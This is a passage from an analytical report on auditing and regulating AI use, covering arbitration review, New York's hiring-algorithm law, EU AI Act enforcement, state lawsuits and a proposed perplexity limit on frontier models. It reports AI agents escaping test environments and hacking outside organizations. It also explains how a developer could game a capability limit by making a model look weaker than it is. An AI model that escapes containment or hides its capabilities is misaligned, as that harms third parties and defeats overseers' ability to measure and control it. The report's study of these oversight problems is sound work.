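| | False citations | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 25 | 25 |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught | 23 | 4 |
| Catch rate | 92% | 16% |
| Genuine errors that reviewers corrected | 46 | 12 |
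| Estimated genuine errors in the original drafts | 50 | 75 |
| Estimated genuine errors left after sign-off | 4 | 63 |

The estimates divide the number of genuine corrections by the catch rate, so 12 corrected errors of reasoning at a catch rate of 16% imply about 75 in total. The record of corrections alone would make false citations look like the bigger problem, because the reviewers fixed almost four times as many of them. An institution that relied on that record might spend its next training budget on citations, even though an estimated 63 of the 67 remaining errors are in the reasoning.

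The overall catch rate of 54% would also mislead, because reviewers who paid moderate attention to everything could have the same rate. The reviewers here look up citations thoroughly but barely test the argument, much as arbitrators would if they worried only about annulment.

Careful arbitrators may also miss errors of reasoning, however, because these are harder to find. To learn whether the arbitrators made too little effort or the errors were too difficult, the institution can give the same drafts to a few experts with ample time and instructions to look for mistakes. If the experts find 18 of the 25 reasoning errors, the arbitrators could have found many more than the four they did. If the experts find only five, asking the arbitrators to try harder will achieve little, and the institution should consider keeping AI out of that part of the award.

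Twenty-five planted errors of each type is a small sample. With four reasoning errors caught, the true catch rate for that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 35%, which would put the number of genuine reasoning errors between roughly 35 and 190. The gap between the catch rates for citation and reasoning errors is still far too large to be chance. The estimates also assume that planted errors are as hard to find as genuine ones, so the institution should copy mistakes that experts have found in real drafts instead of inventing obvious ones.

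A test that uses planted errors should also count false alarms, where a reviewer changes a passage that was sound. A reviewer who rewrites every paragraph will remove all 50 planted errors, but also a lot of sound reasoning. If one group catches 40 errors and wrongly changes 30 sound passages, and another catches 42 and wrongly changes 600, the first group is reviewing more carefully.

### Time, corrections and second decisions

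Other tests take less work but are easier to misread. Software can record how long a draft stays open before the arbitrator signs it. A 30-page draft has about 12,000 words, which take around 50 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so an arbitrator who signs after five minutes has not read it. A two-hour record is weaker evidence of reading, because the arbitrator may have left the draft open during lunch. More arbitrators will leave drafts open unread if the institution penalizes short times. The institution could use the records to choose which awards to examine more closely, without setting a minimum time.

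The share of drafts that reviewers change is also ambiguous. If it falls from 10% to 4% in a year, the AI tool may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Planting errors in some drafts can show which happened. If reviewers still catch as many of these errors as before, the tool has probably improved.

Planted errors cannot show whether an arbitrator reached her own view of who should win. To test this, an institution could take a sample of closed cases and ask a second arbitrator to decide each one from the file, without seeing the AI draft or the original award. Careful arbitrators also disagree, so the institution would need to know how often two arbitrators working without AI reach different results. If they differ in 15 of 100 cases, and signed AI drafts differ from an independent decision in 16, sign-off looks sound. If the drafts differ in 35, either the AI is misleading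 arbitrators or they are not correcting it.

Even close agreement may only mean that the AI is usually right and the arbitrators accept whatever it writes. An experiment with mock cases could test this. The institution would choose closely balanced disputes, prepare two AI drafts for each, one finding for the claimant and one for the respondent, and give each arbitrator one at random. Suppose 70% of arbitrators find for the claimant after reading the claimant's version and 40% after reading the respondent's. The draft has determined the winner in at least 30% of cases, even if every arbitrator signed a statement of independent judgment. Some influence is reasonable, because a good draft may contain an argument that the arbitrator had missed. But a party whose case depended on which draft the arbitrator happened to receive has not had the independent decision it paid for.

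## Judging regulators that act after AI is in use

A court can review an award only after someone challenges it, but a regulator can inspect a company that nobody has complained about. The regulator can also demand internal records, check a random sample and fine the company directly. An inspector with these powers could ask for an arbitrator's drafts, which a losing party almost never sees.

A court has to rule on every challenge properly brought to it, but a regulator chooses how to spend a limited budget. It can leave a law almost unenforced because its staff are busy or its leaders have other priorities. To judge whether its powers give companies a reason to be careful, we need to know what it can see, how likely it is to act, who pays when it does, and whether conduct has changed. New York City's law on hiring algorithms is the best place to start because researchers and government auditors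 have both examined it. The European Commission's new powers and a group of American state lawsuits involve much larger penalties but have produced few results so far.

### What New York's hiring law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. The city enacted it in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish the results, and notify applicants. Applicants can ask for a different form of assessment, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it.

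The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 40 of every 100 men and 28 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 28 divided by 40, or 0.7. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies by publishing that figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city expected publicity and the fear of lawsuits to push employers toward fairer tools.

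The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 45% is therefore exempt. If those weights were reversed, it would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to dispute the decision.

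### What employers published

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. After checking the students' findings, the researchers counted 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 (5%) had published an audit and 12 (4%) had published a notice. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

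These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might use no covered tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might have hidden a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call null compliance. Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published audits were suspiciously favorable. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, although the employer may have stopped using the tool.

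An employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case, while the penalty for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A lawyer might reasonably advise the employer to risk the penalty.

Wright and colleagues did find one clear change in conduct. A company that used hiring tools elsewhere told them it had stopped using the tools for New York jobs to comply with the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on how the company chose people instead, and the law does not require employers to measure bias in human decisions.

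### How the city looked for violations

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department received two complaints in those two years, according to an IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

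Part of the reason was that complaints did not get through. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even a working helpline would have received few complaints, because an applicant who gets no interview rarely knows whether software rejected her.

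The department also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped it judge whether an auditor had used sound methods.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. The department therefore checked companies that had at least tried to comply, while those that published nothing escaped review. An employer in New York could avoid the department's attention by deciding that its tool was exempt. Chilean officials had a similar incentive to use direct purchases when auditors examined open auctions more closely.

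It is not clear how much more the department could have done. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate proactively or compel disclosure, but according to Timko and Schmidt's summary of the Comptroller's audit, the law allows proactive enforcement. The two sources may mean different things by "proactive." Anyone can read an audit that an employer has published, but finding out whether an employer that has published nothing uses a covered tool requires its cooperation or a legal power to demand records.

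The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread violations. The second reason is weak, because the department would have little evidence of violations whether they were rare or common.

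The department has had new leaders since January 2026, and Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* describes a tougher approach to consumer protection. The first priorities were hidden fees and subscription traps, not hiring software. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Neither the tougher approach nor the order for a study shows that more employers now audit their tools. Repeating the 2023 search of employers' websites would be an easy first check, although it would not solve the problem of null compliance.

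### Complaints compared with random inspection

The penalties in Local Law 144 are large enough to influence employers if the city imposes them. A violation that lasts a year could cost $547,500 at the maximum rate. The table below assumes that an audit costs $20,000 and that 2,000 employers in the city use covered tools. Those two figures and the number of inspections are invented, but one complaint a year matches the reported total. The last row uses the department's record of finding one problem where the Comptroller found 17.

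| How the department finds violations | Chance of review in a year | Chance that it spots the violation | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complaint a year | 0.05% | 100% | $274 |
| 100 random inspections, done thoroughly | 5% | 100% | $27,375 |
| 100 random inspections, done as in the review of 32 companies | 5% | 6% | $1,610 |

Only the thorough inspections give an employer a financial reason to pay for the audit. If the penalty were set at the minimum of $500 a day, the expected penalty would fall to $9,125, and even thorough inspections would not be enough. The table also leaves out the risk that a published audit will help someone sue, which makes staying silent more attractive.

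Random inspection also measures how many employers break the law. If 100 random inspections found 20 violations, the true rate would probably be between 13% and 29%. Regulators could learn almost nothing about the rate from two complaints. Repeating the inspections every year would show whether conduct was improving.

The drawback of random inspections is that inspectors spend most of their time on companies that have done nothing wrong. Complaints are more efficient when the person harmed can recognize the fault, as Shavell argued about appeals. But a rejected applicant cannot calculate an impact ratio from her own rejection. A regulator could therefore respond to complaints about missing notices, which applicants can see, and use random inspections to find biased or unaudited tools.

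Inspectors also need a list to sample from, and New York has none for employers that use hiring algorithms. DCWP does have one for employment agencies, and in one week of February 2026 it carried out citywide inspections and sent compliance notices to more than 270 registered businesses (DCWP, 2026). The city could create a similar list for Local Law 144 by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims an exemption, why. Inspectors could then check a sample of the employers that claimed to be exempt, and the city could punish a false statement more easily than it can now punish a failure to disclose.

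### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives the regulator much more information. Its rules for general-purpose models, the type behind chatbots and AI agents, took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

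The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the source code, the servers and the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. This should make it harder for a company to learn which tests to prepare for, which is a common way that compliance becomes box-ticking.

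The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if the case is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and it has preliminary grounds to believe that the developer broke the rules. Before fining the developer, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to decide on the fine, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

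The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, so even a 1% chance of the maximum fine would justify spending up to €6 million to avoid it. The developer pays the fine itself, and losing access to the European market could cost it considerably more.

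The likelihood of action is harder to estimate. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is a small team to evaluate large companies' systems, but it has far fewer companies to watch than New York's department does. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An employee can use it to report a skipped safety test, which no customer could discover, so it partly solves the problem that made complaints ineffective in New York.

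### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. During cybersecurity evaluations in July, OpenAI's models got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

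Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews. The Commission had already sent requests to some developers by early September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says that not every developer received one, because officials had been in close contact with some of them. The Commission is therefore choosing which developers to question rather than sampling at random, which makes sense when there are only a few companies and two have had public accidents. However, a developer on good terms with officials may receive less scrutiny than it needs.

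As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission told Bloomberg it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January.

Even then, the Commission may find that it has no power over the conduct. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts told reporters in October that the exemption could cover both incidents because they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources described the opposing argument, that the escapes could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

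The exemption makes sense in part because a developer has to test whether a model can hack before it can make the model safe, and it may test less if every bad result could lead to a fine. But these agents broke into other organizations' systems without being released, which undercuts the usual argument for exempting research, that an unreleased product cannot hurt the public. A narrower exemption could protect a company from fines for what a test reveals while still requiring it to keep the test contained.

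Whether the exemption covers internal testing matters more than the size of the fine. If it does, a fine of €600 million would deter careless testing no more than a fine of €15 million. The exemption might also encourage developers to do their riskiest work before release, when the Commission has less power. They would still face possible lawsuits from the organizations that their agents hacked, and damage to their reputations.

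No public evidence yet shows that the new powers have made testing safer. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, before the Commission could enforce the rules, so the disclosure shows at most that the company anticipated them. The best evidence would be a comparison of how many times agents escaped per thousand tests before and after August 2026. Only the developers have those records, but the Commission could demand them and publish the totals.

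### Eight states against OpenAI

American states have used older laws against the same company. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts for violating consumer protection law. They allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to harm themselves or others (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The suits also cover the agents that hacked other companies. These allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

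According to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, such as parental controls and break reminders. It conceded that no system is perfect and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. A company facing a costly new requirement has an interest in its competitors facing it too, although common rules could also protect more users.

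An attorney general has no inspectors inside OpenAI and learns of harm mainly when users or their families report it. Families are more likely to notice a dangerous conversation than applicants are to notice a biased score, because the chat may still be on the person's phone. A lawsuit can then reveal more, since American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. Those documents could be important in the first state suit, which Florida filed on 1 June, because it alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

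Whether a state sues depends partly on politics. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023 over its social media platforms. The Meta case shows that this kind of review can achieve a lot, but slowly. In August 2026, about three years after the states sued, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram.

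OpenAI would pay any penalties and damages itself. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, and that some of their demands would restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models share human values. If a court agreed, a lawsuit about past conduct would create a form of pre-approval for future models. Judges may hesitate to go that far under laws written to stop deceptive advertising and sales.

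In August, two months after Florida sued and two months before the eight states did, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before its release. The timing is consistent with OpenAI responding to the threat of state lawsuits, but the company also faced dozens of private suits and bad publicity, and it may have planned the change before any state sued.

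The new version may not have made teenagers much safer. Common Sense Media, a group that assesses technology for families, reported in October that some of the protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until they worked. To measure any improvement, a regulator could have testers pose as teenagers, send the same set of risky messages to the old and new versions, and count the dangerous replies. The regulator would need to keep some of the messages secret and change them regularly, or OpenAI could fix only the replies to those messages.

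## How licensing and pre-approval work, and how they fail

A regulator that tests a chatbot after teenagers have started using it can only prevent further harm. It could instead require the chatbot to pass the same test before release. Arbitration has a small working example of such pre-approval. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) reads every draft award before its arbitrators may sign it.

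### Checking an award before anyone signs it

The ICC Court that does this reading is a body of experienced lawyers and arbitrators, not a court of law. Under the ICC's rules (ICC, 2021), it can require changes to the form of an award, but on substance it can only draw the arbitrators' attention to a point and must leave them free to decide. The arbitrators cannot issue the award until the Court has approved its form. The law firm HSF Kramer (2016) says the procedure exists because an outside reader can spot errors, gaps and unclear reasoning.

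The table combines figures from ICC for 2023, HSF Kramer (2025) for 2024 and ICC's *Dispute Resolution 2025 Statistics* (2026) for 2025. The last column shows returned drafts as a share of all drafts approved or returned that year. This is a share of decisions rather than of awards, because a returned draft can be resubmitted and approved later.

| Year | Approved | Approved with points for the arbitrators to consider | Returned for more work | Share returned |
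|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 520 | 512 | 42 | 7.5% |
| 2024 | 577 | not given | 71 | 11.0% |
| 2025 | 607 | 595 | 67 | 9.9% |

The ICC Court commented on 98% of drafts in 2025 and passed only 12 without comment. This rate is a poor measure of quality, since a comment may concern a typing error or a missing step in the argument. Returning a draft is a stronger sign of a problem. The ICC Court does so in about one decision in ten, while English courts upset roughly one award in 100. The gap exists partly because the ICC Court can return a draft for unclear reasoning, which is rarely a ground for annulment.

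None of this shows that scrutiny lowers the annulment rate. Comparing ICC awards with those of institutions that do not read drafts would be a start, but ICC cases may be larger and more complex, and the losing parties may be more willing to go to court. Annulments are also so rare that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take as many awards as it would briefs, or nearly eight years of ICC output. Researchers would learn more, and sooner, if they gave experts the drafts from before and after scrutiny and asked them to count the serious errors in each.

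An ICC reader who looked up the five authorities in the Québec award would have found within minutes that none existed, and the clinic could have avoided a court case. Scrutiny is less likely to reveal that an arbitrator signed AI reasoning without reading it, because a fluent draft looks finished. Scrutiny may even encourage an arbitrator to skip the citation check if she expects the ICC to do it. The ICC could discourage this by cutting the fee for a draft that contains invented authorities. It already cuts fees for lateness, and did so for 47 of the 160 final drafts that arrived late in ordinary cases in 2025.

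### Who certifies high-risk AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires pre-approval for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, but in most cases the maker approves its own system and no outsider has to review it first. The maker must manage the risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. It then checks its own compliance, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark, and registers the system in an EU database.

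There are two main exceptions. Makers of remote biometric identification and similar systems need an outside certifier, called a notified body, unless they fully apply official technical standards. AI inside a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, goes through that product's approval procedure, which often also involves a notified body.

AI for judges and arbitrators is on the self-assessment list. The entry covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, and systems intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution. The Act's preamble limits the second group to proceedings that have legal effects for the parties, as arbitration does, and excludes administrative tasks such as anonymizing documents. A system that analyzes the issues and drafts an award, like the American Arbitration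 Association's, would almost certainly be high-risk if its maker offered it in the EU, and the maker itself would certify it.

A maker is exempt from the high-risk duties if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only improves work a person has finished. A tool that looks up citations might qualify. The maker decides this itself and must document its decision, much as New York employers decide for themselves whether the hiring law applies to them.

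General chatbots are harder to classify because classification depends on what the maker intends the system for, and most makers do not market their chatbots for writing awards. The Act can treat someone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use as its new maker, with all the duties that follow. It is unclear whether an arbitrator who asks ChatGPT to draft her reasons has done this, and if she has, she is probably unaware of it.

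Makers do not have to comply with these duties yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or dispute resolution, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then get a grace period unless their design changes significantly, which gives makers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone.

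Until at least the end of 2027, nobody can measure whether Europe's version of pre-approval makes AI safer. Judging by its design, self-assessment may help an honest maker find faults it would otherwise have missed, but a careless maker can complete the same file without looking hard. The authorities can demand the file later and fine the maker, so for most high-risk systems the incentive to do the assessment properly still comes from later review.

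### Clearing medical devices by comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved far more AI products than any other Western regulator, nearly all of them through 510(k), a procedure that compares a new device with an older one. The manufacturer names a legally marketed device, called the predicate, and shows that the new device has the same intended use. The new device must also have the same technological features, or different ones that do not raise new questions of safety and are backed by data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The riskiest devices need full approval, which normally requires clinical evidence. Manufacturers of a new type of low- or moderate-risk device can ask the FDA to classify it.

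The comparison saves time, but its value depends on the predicate. Suppose reviewers accept a new scan-reading program that detects two percentage points fewer tumors than its predicate, because the difference is within the margin of error. If each program then serves as the predicate for the next, detection could fall from 95% to 85% in five generations without any reviewer approving a large drop. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which examined the procedure at the FDA's request, concluded that 510(k) clearance did not reliably screen for safety and effectiveness and recommended replacing it, but the FDA kept it.

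Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024 were involved in a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation on record.

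The 6% recall rate is a poor measure of how often the FDA wrongly cleared a device, because many recalls only require a software update, and companies that monitor their products well recall them more often than companies that do not. The timing of recalls is more informative, because a fault that appears in the first year was probably there when the FDA cleared the device, and a test on real patients might have found it. The study cannot show how many faulty devices clearance kept off the market, which one would need to know to judge the procedure as a whole.

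AI devices also change more often than hip implants. Since December 2022, American law has let a manufacturer ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, through what the agency calls a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their risks. A company whose software spots strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it still detects at least 90% of strokes in a fixed test set. If the new version detects 88%, the company cannot use the plan to release it. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety needs a new clearance.

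### China's filing system

China requires companies to get approval before offering a chatbot to the public, although the official term is "filing". The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued the rules, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which officials take to include most public chatbots. A company that uses a model only internally is exempt.

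The company first assesses its own service, or pays someone to do so. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, which can test the model and ask for changes before passing the application to the national office. If both offices are satisfied, the CAC publishes the service's name and filing number. A company that builds an app on a model that has already been filed goes through a simpler local registration. The CAC had listed 302 filed services by the end of 2024.

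A technical standard from early 2024 requires companies to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and trade secrets. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit is a sensible check on over-caution, because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass.

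These numbers make the test easy to apply and easy to prepare for. The company writes the questions, so it can train the model on very similar ones. A model that passes may still give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. The standard also reflects the government's priorities and lists political content first among the risks, so a model could pass comfortably and still be good at hacking. Filing probably changes what companies do, since they cannot legally launch without a filing number, but much of the change is toward political control rather than safety as other countries understand it.

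The CAC still has to police the market despite requiring approval, because a rule that requires permission depends on someone finding those who never asked for it. In the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 AI products that broke its rules.

### Proposals for licensing frontier models

Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, made the best-known early case for an American agency to regulate algorithms. He argued that courts would struggle to deal with harm from complex algorithms after the fact, because it would be hard to work out who was responsible or why the algorithm had behaved as it did. The agency he proposed would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they were, set standards for testing and disclosure, and require pre-approval only for the most dangerous or opaque ones.

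Malgieri and Pasquale go further in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024). They would make high-risk AI unlawful by default and let a company use it only after showing that it was accurate, fair and not manipulative, and had a legitimate purpose. This would reverse the burden of proof. An employer would have to justify its software before anyone applied, whereas under Local Law 144 a rejected applicant has to suspect that the software treated her unfairly.

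In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give three reasons why ordinary regulation may fail for the most capable general-purpose models. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent once people have access to a model, and a model can spread quickly if someone steals it or releases the weights. They want governments to develop safety standards, require developers to report on their models, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release of frontier models and perhaps their development. The third reason is the strongest argument for acting early, because nobody can recall a model from every computer that has downloaded it, whereas an Indian court can set aside a tribunal's ruling.

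Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that the comparison with medicines holds. Carpenter is a political scientist who has written a major history of the FDA. Their paper, *An FDA for AI?*, describes approval regulation as permission that depends on experiments the company must carry out. A drug is a stable chemical with a stated use, so a trial can estimate how many patients it helps and harms. A frontier model is harder to define because it may be retrained or built into thousands of other products. It may be impossible to assign probabilities to the worst harms, some of which could spread well beyond the users. Many firms may also share responsibility for the result. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule approval out, but they suggest that governments first learn from lighter forms of regulation and improve the tests.

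The comparison between AI and drugs fails most clearly in testing. A trial with 3,000 patients can show that a serious side effect probably affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. A developer can test a model with far more than 3,000 questions, but those questions are not a random sample of what the public will ask, let alone of what a determined attacker will try.

### A proposed limit and how to get around it

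On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a kind of pre-approval by agreement between companies. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The proposal is a standard rather than a license because, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

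They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage in small pieces, called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln p over the text, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a score that developers agreed not to go below.

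Unlike most tests, a minimum limit on pre-training perplexity would reward a developer for making its model look less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and no such limit would stop it.

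Another version would be harder to spot. Suppose the model with a perplexity of 8 learns to assign a probability of one in a billion to one type of token that makes up 1% of the text. Its loss rises from 2.08 to about 2.27 (0.99 × 2.08 + 0.01 × 20.7), and its perplexity rises from 8 to about 9.6. The model now looks considerably weaker, but it can still do almost everything it could do before.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls OpenAI's data a valuable contribution and publishes Anthropic's own, but finds three drawbacks in using the measure as a limit. One is that a company could make its score worse while giving up almost nothing, as *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, explains.

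Another drawback is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards. Two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o1, had nearly the same perplexity but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower perplexity than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

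Kaplan also objects that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk that models stop doing what people intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its training tasks contributed to recent incidents. The move toward reinforcement learning would be the same shift of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted for workers whose employer measures only one of their tasks. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

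It is uncertain how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models with public weights, ability at a given perplexity has risen 52% as fast as ability at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for them, particularly because companies under a limit would put more effort into the methods still allowed.

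Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect people to notice blatant gaming and tighten the standard in response. Auditors could read the training data and code, and could briefly retrain a model to reveal abilities that a company had hidden. That seems right for deliberate cheating, but it will be harder to judge a company that changes how its model divides text into tokens, because the change alters the score and may also have a good technical reason.

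Both companies have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI said that it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. A shared limit would hold back its rivals too. Anthropic would prefer a measure that does not favor companies with a different mix of training. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 are a serious problem for any limit that relies on perplexity alone.

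### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX passed one of the most demanding approval processes in any industry. Two of the planes then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing paid the salaries of the employees who evaluated its designs for the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of those who responded reported potential undue pressure.

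Boeing's early safety assessment said that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights in 2016, the company raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software operate at low speed, but the assessment the FAA received still gave the old figure. The responsible FAA officials did not know how powerful MCAS had become when the agency agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

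The whole approval was box-ticking, because the file was complete and the right people had signed it, but it described a different system from the one on the aircraft. Boeing also had a commercial reason to present the MAX as a minor update of a plane the FAA first certified in 1967, because airlines would then avoid costly simulator training for their pilots. Manufacturers that rely on a predicate device also have a commercial reason to play down what is new.

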